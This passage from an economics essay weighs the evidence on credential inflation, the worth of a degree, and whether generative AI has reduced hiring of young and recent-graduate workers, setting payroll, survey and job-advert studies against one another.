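Average pay across all 100 workers is 2,260 in every row because the jobs don't change. The gap between graduate and non-graduate pay is roughly what one more person can expect to gain from a degree, and it is largest when seventy graduates have taken every middling job. The degree premium rises from 45% to 59%, even though the average graduate earns 15% less than before. Someone who looked only at the premium might conclude that employers wanted more graduates.

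In a 1972 essay quoted on Econlib, Thurow called this kind of education a "defensive necessity". People study just to keep the income they already have, as Hirsch's crowd stands on tiptoe to keep its view. Thurow contrasted this with wage competition, which is close to the human capital account. Under wage competition, other people's degrees cannot hurt a worker without one, and may help by making such workers scarcer.

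### Job adverts after 2008

The Great Recession let economists see whether employers ask for higher qualifications when applicants are plentiful. Fuller and Raman (2017), in *Dismissed by Degrees*, cite an estimate from 68 million online adverts that the share in which employers asked for at least a bachelor's degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, then fell as the labour market tightened.

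A recession changes much else besides the number of applicants, so the economists Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance studied a rise in job seekers that the recession had not caused, the return of American soldiers from Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Equitable Growth's *The U.S. job skills mismatch and up-skilling*, requirements rose more in the occupations that veterans were more likely to enter. This is good evidence for Thurow's queue, since the veterans lengthened it without changing the work. Modestino and her co-authors estimated that the larger number of job seekers explained about 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010, which leaves most of the rise to other causes.

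Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, tested whether the higher requirements lasted, using nearly 100 million job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 in 381 American metropolitan areas. They predicted each area's job losses from its mix of industries, then compared areas where predicted losses were large with areas where they were small. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of adverts with any education requirement rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit areas. In 2015 the difference was still 4.1 points, 76% of the original effect, although unemployment in the two groups had converged.

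In 2007 about a third of job adverts in both Detroit and Pittsburgh had an education requirement. The recession hit Detroit much harder, and by 2010 the share had risen nearly 10 percentage points more there than in Pittsburgh. Detroit's requirements were still higher in 2015.

Hershbein and Kahn argued that the recession had pushed firms to reorganise around computers and hire people who could work with them, and that employers were not simply taking advantage of a crowded market. They also criticised Modestino, Shoag and Ballance for relying too heavily on a brief dip in requirements in 2012. The two sets of results may be closer than this dispute suggests. If 30% of the rise came from plentiful applicants and disappeared with them, 70% would remain, which is not far from the 76% that Hershbein and Kahn found. The comparison is loose, because one figure describes the whole country and the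 other describes the difference between areas.

### The same job or a better one?

Telling credential inflation from a real change in the work requires comparing adverts for the same occupation, then checking whether the tasks, pay and equipment changed along with the requirement. Even comparing adverts can mislead. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, the share of adverts asking for a bachelor's degree rose from 17% in 2007 to 27% in 2010–2015, but the share asking for a high-school diploma also rose, from 9% to 20%. Among adverts that named a level, the average level required fell slightly. Employers were writing longer adverts, so part of the rise came from stating requirements they had previously left out.

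Adverts were getting longer everywhere, so comparing areas within the same year removes this problem. Hershbein and Kahn found that almost all of the extra rise in requirements in hard-hit areas happened within occupations. Adverts there also became more likely to ask for computer, analytical and problem-solving skills. Firms that bought more computers raised their requirements more, and pay in routine office jobs grew slightly faster in the hard-hit areas. An employer who was only being choosy would have no reason to buy equipment or raise pay. The requests for skills are weaker evidence, because an advert can ask for problem-solving skills the job doesn't need, just as it can ask for an unnecessary degree.

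Fuller and Raman also found signs of degree inflation when they compared job adverts from 2015 with the qualifications of people in those jobs. Of the adverts for supervisors of production workers, 67% asked for a degree, but only 16% of people in the job had one. For supervisors of office staff, the shares were 70% and 34%, and nine of the ten skills that employers listed most often were the same whether or not the advert asked for a degree. By this method, they estimated that 6.2 million jobs were at risk of closing to people without degrees.

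That number is probably too high, because many employers seem not to have enforced the requirement. In 2010, 71% of adverts for office supervisors asked for a degree, and 31% of supervisors had one. Employers posted 171,000 adverts for supervisors in 2015, equal to about 12% of the 1.4 million jobs. If they had replaced 12% of supervisors each year, and 70% of the new hires had degrees, the share with degrees would have reached about 49% by 2015, but it reached only 34%. Some of the new hires would have been supervisors at other firms, and their moves would not change the overall share, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many employers hired people without the degree they had asked for.

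Unlike the employer in the example, these employers also paid more when they required a degree. Adverts for office supervisors offered an average of $65,200 if they asked for a degree and $51,100 if they did not. Perhaps the better-paid jobs were in larger offices or more expensive cities, which a list of ten skills would not show. Fuller and Raman believe that employers were wasting money. In their survey of 600 business and human resources leaders, most paid graduates 11–30% more in such jobs, and many said that experienced non-graduates did as well or nearly as well. The survey recorded managers' impressions and did not measure output, but managers who think they are overpaying for degrees have a reason to stop asking for them.

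### Dropping the requirement

Many large American companies have announced that they would drop degree requirements (Fuller, 2022). Burning Glass Institute's *The Emerging Degree Reset* (2022) projected that this could open another 1.4 million jobs to people without degrees within five years. Employers that removed the degree from an advert tended to ask instead for skills they had assumed graduates would have, such as writing, communication and attention to detail. This suggests that they had been using the degree largely as a signal of these skills.

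Hiring changed much less than the adverts did. *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), by Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin, found that when large firms dropped the degree requirement for a job, the share of new hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Because firms had dropped the requirement for only a small share of their jobs, fewer than 1 in 700 hires in 2023 benefited. About 45% of the firms changed their adverts but not the kind of people they hired, while more than a third hired noticeably more people without degrees.

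Thurow's queue explains why the effect was so small. Removing the degree requirement from an advert lets non-graduates apply, but graduates still apply too, and an employer who thinks they will be cheaper to train will still choose them. The firms that did change their hiring had to find another way to judge applicants.

Degree requirements in job adverts may now be rising. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 19.3% of American adverts required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6% two years earlier. It attributes a substantial part of the rise to higher requirements within occupations. But when it held the mix of job titles at its 2019 level, the share rose only from 18.5% in March 2024 to 18.6% in November 2025. Most of the recent increase therefore seems to come from changes in which jobs employers were advertising.

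### Down the job ladder

Falling demand for graduates can also push them into jobs that do not need a degree, even if their number does not rise. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that this happened in the United States after the technology boom ended in 2000. Graduates took jobs that less educated people had held, and those people moved into lower-skilled jobs or, in some cases, left the labour force. This began well before the 2008 crisis, which only made it more obvious.

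Beaudry and colleagues' explanation is that skilled office work builds up a stock, such as computer systems. A bank that hires 100 people to create its systems may need only 30 to maintain them. Demand for graduates can therefore fall once the systems are built, even if they work well and the bank keeps using them.

In the example with fifty graduates, suppose ten of the thirty graduate-type jobs disappear. Twenty graduates keep theirs, and the other thirty take middling jobs. That leaves ten middling jobs for the fifty people without degrees. Of those fifty, ten get the middling jobs, thirty take the lowest-paid jobs and ten have no job. No graduate has become unemployed, so a fall in demand for graduates may do the most harm to people who never went to university.

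Hershbein and Kahn think some of these graduates may not have moved down at all. If a clerk's job now involves analysing data, a graduate who takes it may have stayed at the same level, or moved down less than it appears from the job title. They accept that such jobs are probably still less attractive than traditional graduate work. Probably some graduates did move down and some jobs did become more skilled, but the change in the work can explain why less educated people left the labour force only if they could not learn the new tasks or did not get the chance to.

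### When graduates create graduate jobs

Thurow's model assumes that adding graduates doesn't change the number of good jobs. Economists who disagree argue that firms choose technology to suit the available workers, so a larger supply of graduates leads them to invest in equipment and ways of working that need graduates. If the extra thirty graduates in the example led firms to turn twenty middling jobs into graduate-type ones, every graduate would have a suitable job, and the degree requirement would reflect a real change in the work.

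Germany offers a good test. The number of people gaining a first degree there rose from about 173,000 in 2002 to 310,000 in 2012, mostly because more school-leavers qualified for university and wanted to go. The authorities had not planned this and kept underestimating it. *Early Career Effects of Entering the Labor Market During Higher Education Expansion* (Goehausen and Thomsen, 2024) used social-security records to follow nearly 315,000 people for up to five years after they started work between 1996 and 2015. It divided the country into 141 local labour markets and compared people who started work in the same region in different years, when the region had more or fewer new graduates for its population. It also removed the effect of nationwide changes.

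Graduates' full-time starting pay was 1.1% lower for each extra new graduate per 1,000 inhabitants. This ratio rose by 1.3 in the average region, so the typical loss was about 1.4%, far less than in a typical recession. The loss disappeared within five years, and graduates who had started in graduate jobs were by then earning about 1% more than they would have without the expansion.

The averages hide differences between workers that fit Thurow's account. Graduates who started in graduate jobs lost no pay at first, but such jobs became harder to get. Those who took other work, mostly simpler clerical jobs, did lose pay at first, and five years later they had at best caught up. Workers with vocational training were mostly unaffected, but those who competed with graduates for the more complex office jobs also lost pay.

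Full-time pay for people without vocational training was 2.1% higher after a year and 2.5% higher after five, which contradicts Thurow's prediction that they would be pushed down the queue. Goehausen and Thomsen attribute the higher pay to a growing shortage of such workers, particularly in health care, social work and education. This is what wage competition predicts. The queue model seems to describe German office work well but the rest of the labour market rather poorly.

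Some of the initial loss that Goehausen and Thomsen found may come from who moves where. More than half of German graduates take their first job outside the region where they studied, and the loss vanished when they matched people to the region where they had probably graduated. Like the comparisons between Chinese provinces, the method also misses any effect that the expansion had on graduates everywhere. Goehausen and Thomsen also did not observe what firms bought, and infer from the pattern of pay that firms adopted new technology.

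Evidence from elsewhere supports the idea that an increase in graduates can raise demand for them. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2023) studied Norwegian areas that gained new colleges in the 1970s and found that skilled workers' pay eventually rose there and firms spent more on research. In Britain, the share of people with degrees roughly tripled between 1993 and 2015, while the degree premium hardly changed. Blundell, Green and Jin (2022) take this as a sign that firms reorganised their work to use more graduates. But a steady premium alone is weak evidence of this, because the premium in the example was almost the same with fifty graduates as with twenty, even though no firm had created a graduate job. In China, a study described in NYU Shanghai's *Does Higher Education Guarantee Higher Pay?* found that university expansion had lowered the return to a degree.

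The German recovery also took place while unemployment was falling, from about 11% in 2005 to under 5% in 2015, so firms had both a reason to invest and the money to do so. A government that expands enrolment because jobs are scarce is counting on firms to create graduate jobs when their sales may still be weak, and the German results do not show that firms would do this.

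## Graduate unemployment and the evidence on AI

The unemployment rate for recent American graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It had been 5.6% in March 2026. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reported that the new rate was the lowest in more than a year, but it was still well above the 3.6% of March 2019.

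Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than American workers in general, but now they have higher. Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* gives 5.6% for graduates and 4.2% for all workers in the first quarter of 2026. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019 and found that by June 2026 the gap was the widest since the figures began in 1990. The comparison is imperfect because the New York Fed's "all workers" are aged 16 to 65 and most have far more experience than a new graduate. But that was also true in the 1990s, when recent graduates had lower unemployment than average, so age alone cannot explain the change. Overall unemployment has kept falling since, reaching 4.0% in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to Berger (2026) in *BLS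 Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

Underemployment is much more common than unemployment. Of recent graduates with jobs, 42.5% were in work that does not normally need a degree, which the New York Fed described at the end of 2025 as the highest rate since 2020. The New York Fed uses a government survey of the education each occupation requires to decide which jobs need a degree. Some of these jobs pay well, and some graduates move on from them quickly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) found that the rate had risen only slightly in three years and that employment had grown in the occupations young graduates usually enter. Most of the 42.5% is therefore a normal feature of early careers in the United States rather than a recent shock.

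China's National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, at 18.9% in August 2026, 18.0% in September and 17.2% in October. The rate usually peaks in late summer, so the fall since August is weak evidence of a change in demand for workers. It also includes people who left school at 16, so it is not a graduate unemployment rate. The rate for ages 25 to 29 was much lower when the bureau first published it, which suggests that the main difficulty is getting a first job.

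### Causes older than AI

Graduates' job prospects had been worsening long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that growth in the demand for labour stopped favouring graduates around 2000. Beaudry and colleagues think graduates began taking less-skilled jobs at about the same time. Since then, graduates' advantage over high-school leavers in finding work has shrunk.

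The gap may have shrunk partly because of changes in who is counted. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, reports that labour force participation fell by 2.6 percentage points among young Americans without a degree between 2006 and 2025, but by only 0.8 points among young graduates. Suppose that 75 of every 100 non-graduates were in the labour force, with 10% of them unemployed, and that 85 of every 100 graduates were, with 5% unemployed. If participation then fell by those amounts and everyone who left the labour force had been unemployed, the unemployment rate would fall to 6.8% for non-graduates and 4.1% for graduates. The gap would narrow from 5 points to less than 3 without any employer hiring or dismissing anyone. This is an extreme case, since people also leave the labour force for other reasons, but it shows that the gap can narrow even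 if employers value degrees as much as before.

American employers have also slowed both hiring and firing. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that the rates at which people start and leave jobs have both fallen since 2022, at every age and whether or not AI can do much of the work. This makes a first job harder to find, though it protects people who already have jobs. If 30% of graduates still searching find a job each month, 34 out of 100 are still looking after three months. If only 20% find one each month, 51 are still looking, even with no layoffs. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate from Georgia Tech who sent about 450 applications in a year and got about 19 interviews but no offer. She would have had a hard time in such a market even without AI.

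AI could itself be one reason that firms are hiring slowly. To find out, economists compare young people in work that AI can do with those in work that it cannot.

### Payroll records

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI systems can do or speed up, and split them into five groups. Software development is in the most exposed group, and cleaning is in the least exposed.

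Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, there were 19% fewer young workers in the exposed jobs than if their numbers had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

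The 19% is not directly comparable with the falls of 13% and then 16% in the 2025 versions of the study. Those came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% comes from a plain comparison of the two groups. By the plain comparison, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the model's results changed more than the plain comparison when they improved their data, which is one reason to prefer the simpler number.

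The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers left AI-exposed jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much there as in other jobs. If employers had been replacing their young staff with AI, departures should have risen.

Two findings make AI a plausible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on requests to Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. The decline also faded with age, which fits a technology that does the simple, checkable work employers usually give to beginners.

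The study has three weaknesses, all of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss. The first is that education may explain part of the gap they found. The change in young workers' employment differed by 18 points between the groups most and least exposed to AI. When they compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halved to 9 points and was barely significant. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, it fell to 6 points and was not significant. Which figure is better depends on why graduate occupations did badly. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, then allowing for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If employers wanted fewer graduates for other reasons, 9 or 6 is closer. Since demand stopped favouring graduates two decades before ChatGPT, the smaller figures deserve a good deal of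 weight.

ADP's clients are also not typical employers, and very few of the firms in the sample have fewer than ten workers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, and might have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, the difference was more than 20 points in both sources. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers fell behind by 7 points in the payroll data but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. Part of that difference between the sources comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but some young people who could not get a job at a bank may also be doing office work in a hospital outside the payroll sample.

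The last weakness is that the two groups of occupations were already moving apart before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs, which were easier to do from home, gained about 13 points on the others in the early months of the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, returning exposed jobs to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. However, a correction after the pandemic should have stopped there.

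### Firms that adopted AI

Occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead, using American CVs and job adverts. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, the number of junior employees fell at adopters relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring, while the number of senior employees kept rising.

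This design addresses the question more directly because it covers employers known to be using AI. Its weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that hired too many juniors during the pandemic and then came under pressure to cut costs might both recruit AI specialists and stop recruiting juniors, without one causing the other. Public CVs also provide little information about people who never got a job.

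Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) covers 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, and uses a language model to judge how much of the work in them AI could do. From late 2023, the average advert described less work that AI could do. Employers' shift towards other types of job explained 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within the same type of job explained about 39%. Adverts for junior jobs changed in both ways. A study that counts workers by job title would miss the changes in tasks. However, the paper has no comparison group, and employers may have rewritten their adverts for reasons unrelated to AI.

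### A household survey with a new measure

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the official American unemployment rate. The survey covers people at every kind of employer and people without a job.

Most measures give each occupation a single score for exposure to AI, although AI systems have improved a great deal since 2022. Dominski, Boes and Lee split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into about 99,000 smaller pieces. They then asked three AI models how much of each piece AI could do at four stages, from before ChatGPT to the AI agents of 2026, which carry out multi-step tasks. Using AI models to rate AI is open to objections, but the increase in an occupation's score matches fairly well how many of its workers say they use AI. The study then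 compared occupations whose scores had risen a lot with occupations that employed similar people but had smaller increases.

From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI. A standard deviation is roughly the difference between the average office-support job and the average computing job. Total employment in exposed occupations did not change significantly. In the years just before ChatGPT, the number of young workers changed at almost the same rate in more and less exposed occupations.

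Job losses were largest among workers under 30 without a degree, where few commentators had looked for them. Employment in this group fell by nearly 10%, compared with about 3% for young graduates, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Customer service representatives made up 35% of the jobs lost by young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, while computing jobs contributed very little to the overall result. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs in the same occupations, so the staff of exposed workplaces became older and better educated. Employers may have hired more qualified people for the same work, which would be credential inflation, or the remaining work may have become harder.

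Dominski and colleagues found no rise in unemployment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. But the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so someone who has never worked in an office cannot count as an unemployed office worker. If employers stop hiring beginners, the number of young workers in the occupation falls but its unemployment rate stays the same. Among graduates of all ages, unemployment in exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point.

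Three-year comparisons give the 8% estimate only when they end in 2026; those that end in 2025 give 3 to 5%. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from growth in jobs such as nursing, where exposure rose little, and hospitals may have been hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Adjusting for how much of each occupation's work people did from home also cut the estimate by up to half.

### New graduates in summer 2026

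Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey to look for the effect among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying, the group where most people expected it. They compared this group's unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 with its rate in the previous four summers. Summer matters because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than during the rest of the year.

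Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one. This made the rate nearly two percentage points higher in general, but there was still no significant increase that summer.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but it does not rule out a slower decline. The summers of 2023, 2024 and 2025 also came after ChatGPT's release, so if AI had already made things worse by then, 2026 would look normal in comparison. AI may also have affected one of the comparison groups, young people without degrees. If Dominski and colleagues are right that this group lost most, graduates could have lost out too without falling behind it. And because a monthly survey includes few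 graduates of exactly this age, it could miss a rise of a percentage point or so.

### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the deterioration began too early for AI to be the main cause. They used monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming.

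Workers in occupations exposed to AI normally face an unemployment risk 20 to 80% lower than other workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March, and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Most of the rise in risk came before ChatGPT's release, and afterwards the risk levelled off. When Frank and colleagues assumed that nothing but ChatGPT had changed, they found a large effect after its release. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the effect vanished.

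Benefit claims mostly cover people who have lost a job, and graduates who have never had one usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore added more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles to their data. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at a lower rate than earlier classes, and this too began before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues also found that graduates whose courses had covered more of the work that language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more in their first job if it was highly exposed. That is hard to reconcile with employers having lost interest in those skills. However, the pay figures are estimates by the company that supplied the profiles, and the data on first jobs end in December 2024.

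Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations about equally sensitive to rates, and found that the gap among young workers hardly changed. Their measure of sensitivity relies on pre-2020 data and works best for goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Higher rates may well explain much of the early deterioration, but they are a poor explanation for the widening in 2025 and 2026.

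Remote work is another possible cause, because firms may be less willing to hire beginners who won't be working alongside colleagues. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher among young graduates in occupations that offer more remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for remote work reduced their 18-point difference only to 15. Jobs that suit remote work also tend to suit AI, so the two effects are hard to separate.

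### Falling, or failing to grow

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the number of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen outright or only relative to other groups. They used the household survey to September 2026 and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on employers' records, to the end of 2025. The table compares their results with the payroll figures. Exposed jobs are the top two-fifths of occupations by exposure in the payroll data, the top fifth of occupations in the household survey and the top fifth of industries in the employers' records.

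| Data | Ages | Period | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | 22–25 | November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% | 19% |
| Household survey | 22–25 | 2022 to July 2025–September 2026 | 0% | +8% | 7% |
| Employers' records (21 states) | 22–24 | 2021–22 to end of 2025 | −13% | +9% | 20% |

All three sources show young workers in exposed jobs falling behind. The household survey shows no fall in their number, but its sample is so small that the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8% to a rise of 9%. The employers' records are much larger and do show a fall, but they classify whole industries, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and one at a building firm does not.

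Meng and Chen then subtracted the same comparison for older workers, since something might have affected exposed jobs at every age. In the household survey, this raised the gap from about 8 points to about 13. The extra 5 points reflect older workers doing better in exposed jobs than elsewhere, so about two-fifths of the gap is not a loss to young people. When Meng and Chen gave small groups of workers the same weight as large ones, the gap shrank from 13 points to 2, which is not significant, but the result from the employers' records held up.

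Meng and Chen also applied the method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Young workers lost about as much ground in the same industries then, roughly 17 and 19 points, compared with 18 points now. Generative AI did not exist, so an ordinary shortage of vacancies can produce a gap of this size. But in those recessions employment in exposed industries fell among older workers too, whereas this time there has been no recession and older workers have kept their jobs. Meng and Chen also looked at 30 periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019, and almost none had a gap even half as large. The comparison shows how badly slow hiring can hurt young people, but it does not identify the cause of the present slowdown.

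### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is mixed, and much of it is less alarming. As Dominski and colleagues note, three studies of government records in the Nordic countries found little effect on young workers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records and found no decline in early careers specific to workplaces that had adopted it. A later round found that nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, with no measurable effect on pay. In Britain, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that employment of young people had fallen in exposed work. In France, Palladino and colleagues (2026) found that employers were hiring fewer young people on permanent contracts in highly exposed jobs, and also ending fewer of those contracts, much like the American pattern.

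Danish and American workers use the same chatbots, so if the technology alone cut junior hiring, it should do so in both countries. American firms may have moved faster from giving staff a chatbot to reorganising work around it. Or the American decline may be due more to local conditions, such as the 2021 hiring boom and the slump in technology jobs that followed.

### How the findings fit together

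Most of the American results can be true at once, because the studies count different people. Frank and colleagues mainly count people who have lost jobs, and AI seems to have caused few of those losses. Brynjolfsson, Hosseini Maasoum and Dominski and their co-authors count people who have jobs, and that number falls when employers stop hiring. Fairlie and Wu count graduates who are looking for work, and someone who fails to get an analyst's job may take a different one and so not be counted.

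The payroll data show how a large gap in employment growth can have only a small effect on unemployment. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample were in the two most exposed groups. A fall of 11% removes about six of them, while growth of 10% among the other 43 adds about four, leaving about two fewer jobs for every 100 young workers. If everyone who missed out became unemployed, the youth unemployment rate would rise by about two points, but some will have found work at firms outside the sample.

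Others may have gone back to university, and this deferral makes the unemployment statistics hard to read. Poleg notes in *Graduate unemployment* that the New York Fed leaves out people enrolled in study, and so do Fairlie and Wu, even in their wider count. If one in six unemployed graduates started a full-time master's degree and stopped looking for work, a rate of 6% would fall to 5.1%. Recent-graduate unemployment rose by 1.6 points between March 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, so even a modest return to study could hide a good part of any AI effect.

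The share of all young people who have a job avoids this problem. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, Meng and Chen put this share at 73.7% in 2019, 72.3% in the first ten months of 2022 and 72.0% from July 2025 to September 2026. It has fallen by 3 people in every 1,000 since ChatGPT's release, much less than in the three years before. AI has therefore not pushed large numbers of young Americans out of work and into unemployment or further study. The share does not measure whether their jobs got worse. Underemployment, which could show this, has risen only slightly.

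Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. In Meng and Chen's household data, the gap was only about 2 points up to June 2025, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 13 points after that. Dominski and colleagues also found the largest declines in 2026. Studies whose data end in 2024 or 2025 could therefore be right to find little effect in their period. The later date fits AI agents, which began to spread through workplaces around then, better than ChatGPT, which was released in 2022. The payroll data fit this explanation less well because they show a gap that has widened steadily since ChatGPT's release. A few quarters of data are also not enough to separate the effect of agents from that of other changes in 2026.

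The evidence is weakest for graduates, the main subject of public debate. In occupations where most workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment had fallen by similar amounts in jobs where AI could do much of the work and jobs where it could do less. In occupations where few have a degree, youth employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and shrank in the most exposed. Together with Dominski's results, this suggests that AI has probably begun to close off clerical and customer service jobs to school-leavers. Young graduates are also finding fewer openings, but the cause could be AI, higher interest rates, or the decline in demand for graduates that began around 2000.

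## How AI changes the skills and signals behind a degree

AI can change what a degree is worth even if graduates keep finding work. It may narrow the gap between what graduates and other workers can do, and it may let weaker students earn a degree with less effort. It may also take over the junior tasks that new graduates used to learn their trade on.

### The graduate's edge in skill

In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve and randomly chose some to use an AI assistant. Without AI, the better-educated participants outperformed the rest by 0.548 standard deviations, meaning that a typical better-educated participant did better than roughly 71% of the less educated. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.139 standard deviations, and that figure fell to about 56%. The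 education gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had helped less-educated participants perform better without teaching them the skills they lacked.

An employer who can provide an AI assistant has less reason to pay for education, at least for work of this kind. But the task was a general one, and much graduate work needs knowledge of a particular field, if only to notice when the AI is wrong.

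Whether AI raises or lowers the value of expertise depends on which tasks it takes over. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) cites research by Autor and Thompson showing that automation raised pay where it removed tasks that needed little expertise and lowered it where it removed expert tasks. For example, a solicitor who no longer has to format contracts can spend more time advising clients. A translator whose software now does the translating is left checking the result, which more people can do.

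Levy Yeyati and colleagues distinguish knowledge that can be written down, which schools teach and AI now readily supplies, from judgement that comes with practice. If each makes the other more useful, AI should lower the return to schooling and raise the return to early experience. They tested this with American pay data from 2018 to June 2026, comparing the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, this return fell by 0.55 points relative to the least exposed occupations, where it stayed at 1.7%. The return to a year of experience rose by about 0.26 points for people three years into their careers and fell slightly for those 25 years in. For a four-year degree, the change takes about 2 points off a pay premium of about 30 points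 within the same occupation.

The schooling result depends on how researchers treat the highest earners, whose pay the survey caps. The Census Bureau changed how it records their pay in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The cap hides the exact pay of 11.5% of workers in exposed occupations but only 0.7% in the others. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the bureau's recorded figures unadjusted, the fall shrank from 0.55 to 0.09, and Absawy (2026), using the same survey, reports a rising education premium. Applying a single cap to every year gave a fall of 0.53. This is the better test, because the recorded figures give every top earner in a month the same pay, whatever their schooling. A comparison between two groups of occupations with little exposure showed a similar fall, although the gap there had been closing before ChatGPT. The return to schooling in exposed jobs has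 probably fallen, but not by much.

The graduate wage premium for the whole American economy has fallen more clearly. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by three economists who put the log premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. That means graduates earned about 87% more than people without a degree in 2022 and about 78% more in 2026. By the economists' estimate, this period has also seen the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that starts in 1914.

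The economists attribute about 28% of the nine-point fall in the college wage premium, or about two and a half points, to AI. By 2026, pay in a fully exposed occupation was about 8.6% lower, relative to one with no exposure, than it would otherwise have been, and graduates work in more exposed occupations on average. The economists describe the pattern as noncausal, and the blogger who posted the abstract did not think AI was driving the change. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) shows that the premium rose in the 1980s and 1990s and then stagnated as growth in demand for graduates slowed. Some of the recent fall may continue that older slowdown.

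In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared occupations near the top of the exposure ranking with those near the bottom. Pay in the highly exposed occupations fell by 4.9% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. In a separate set of records, starting pay fell by 10.8%. If that is right, new hires bore more of the loss than people who stayed in their jobs. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the pay gain linked to AI exposure shrinks as education rises.

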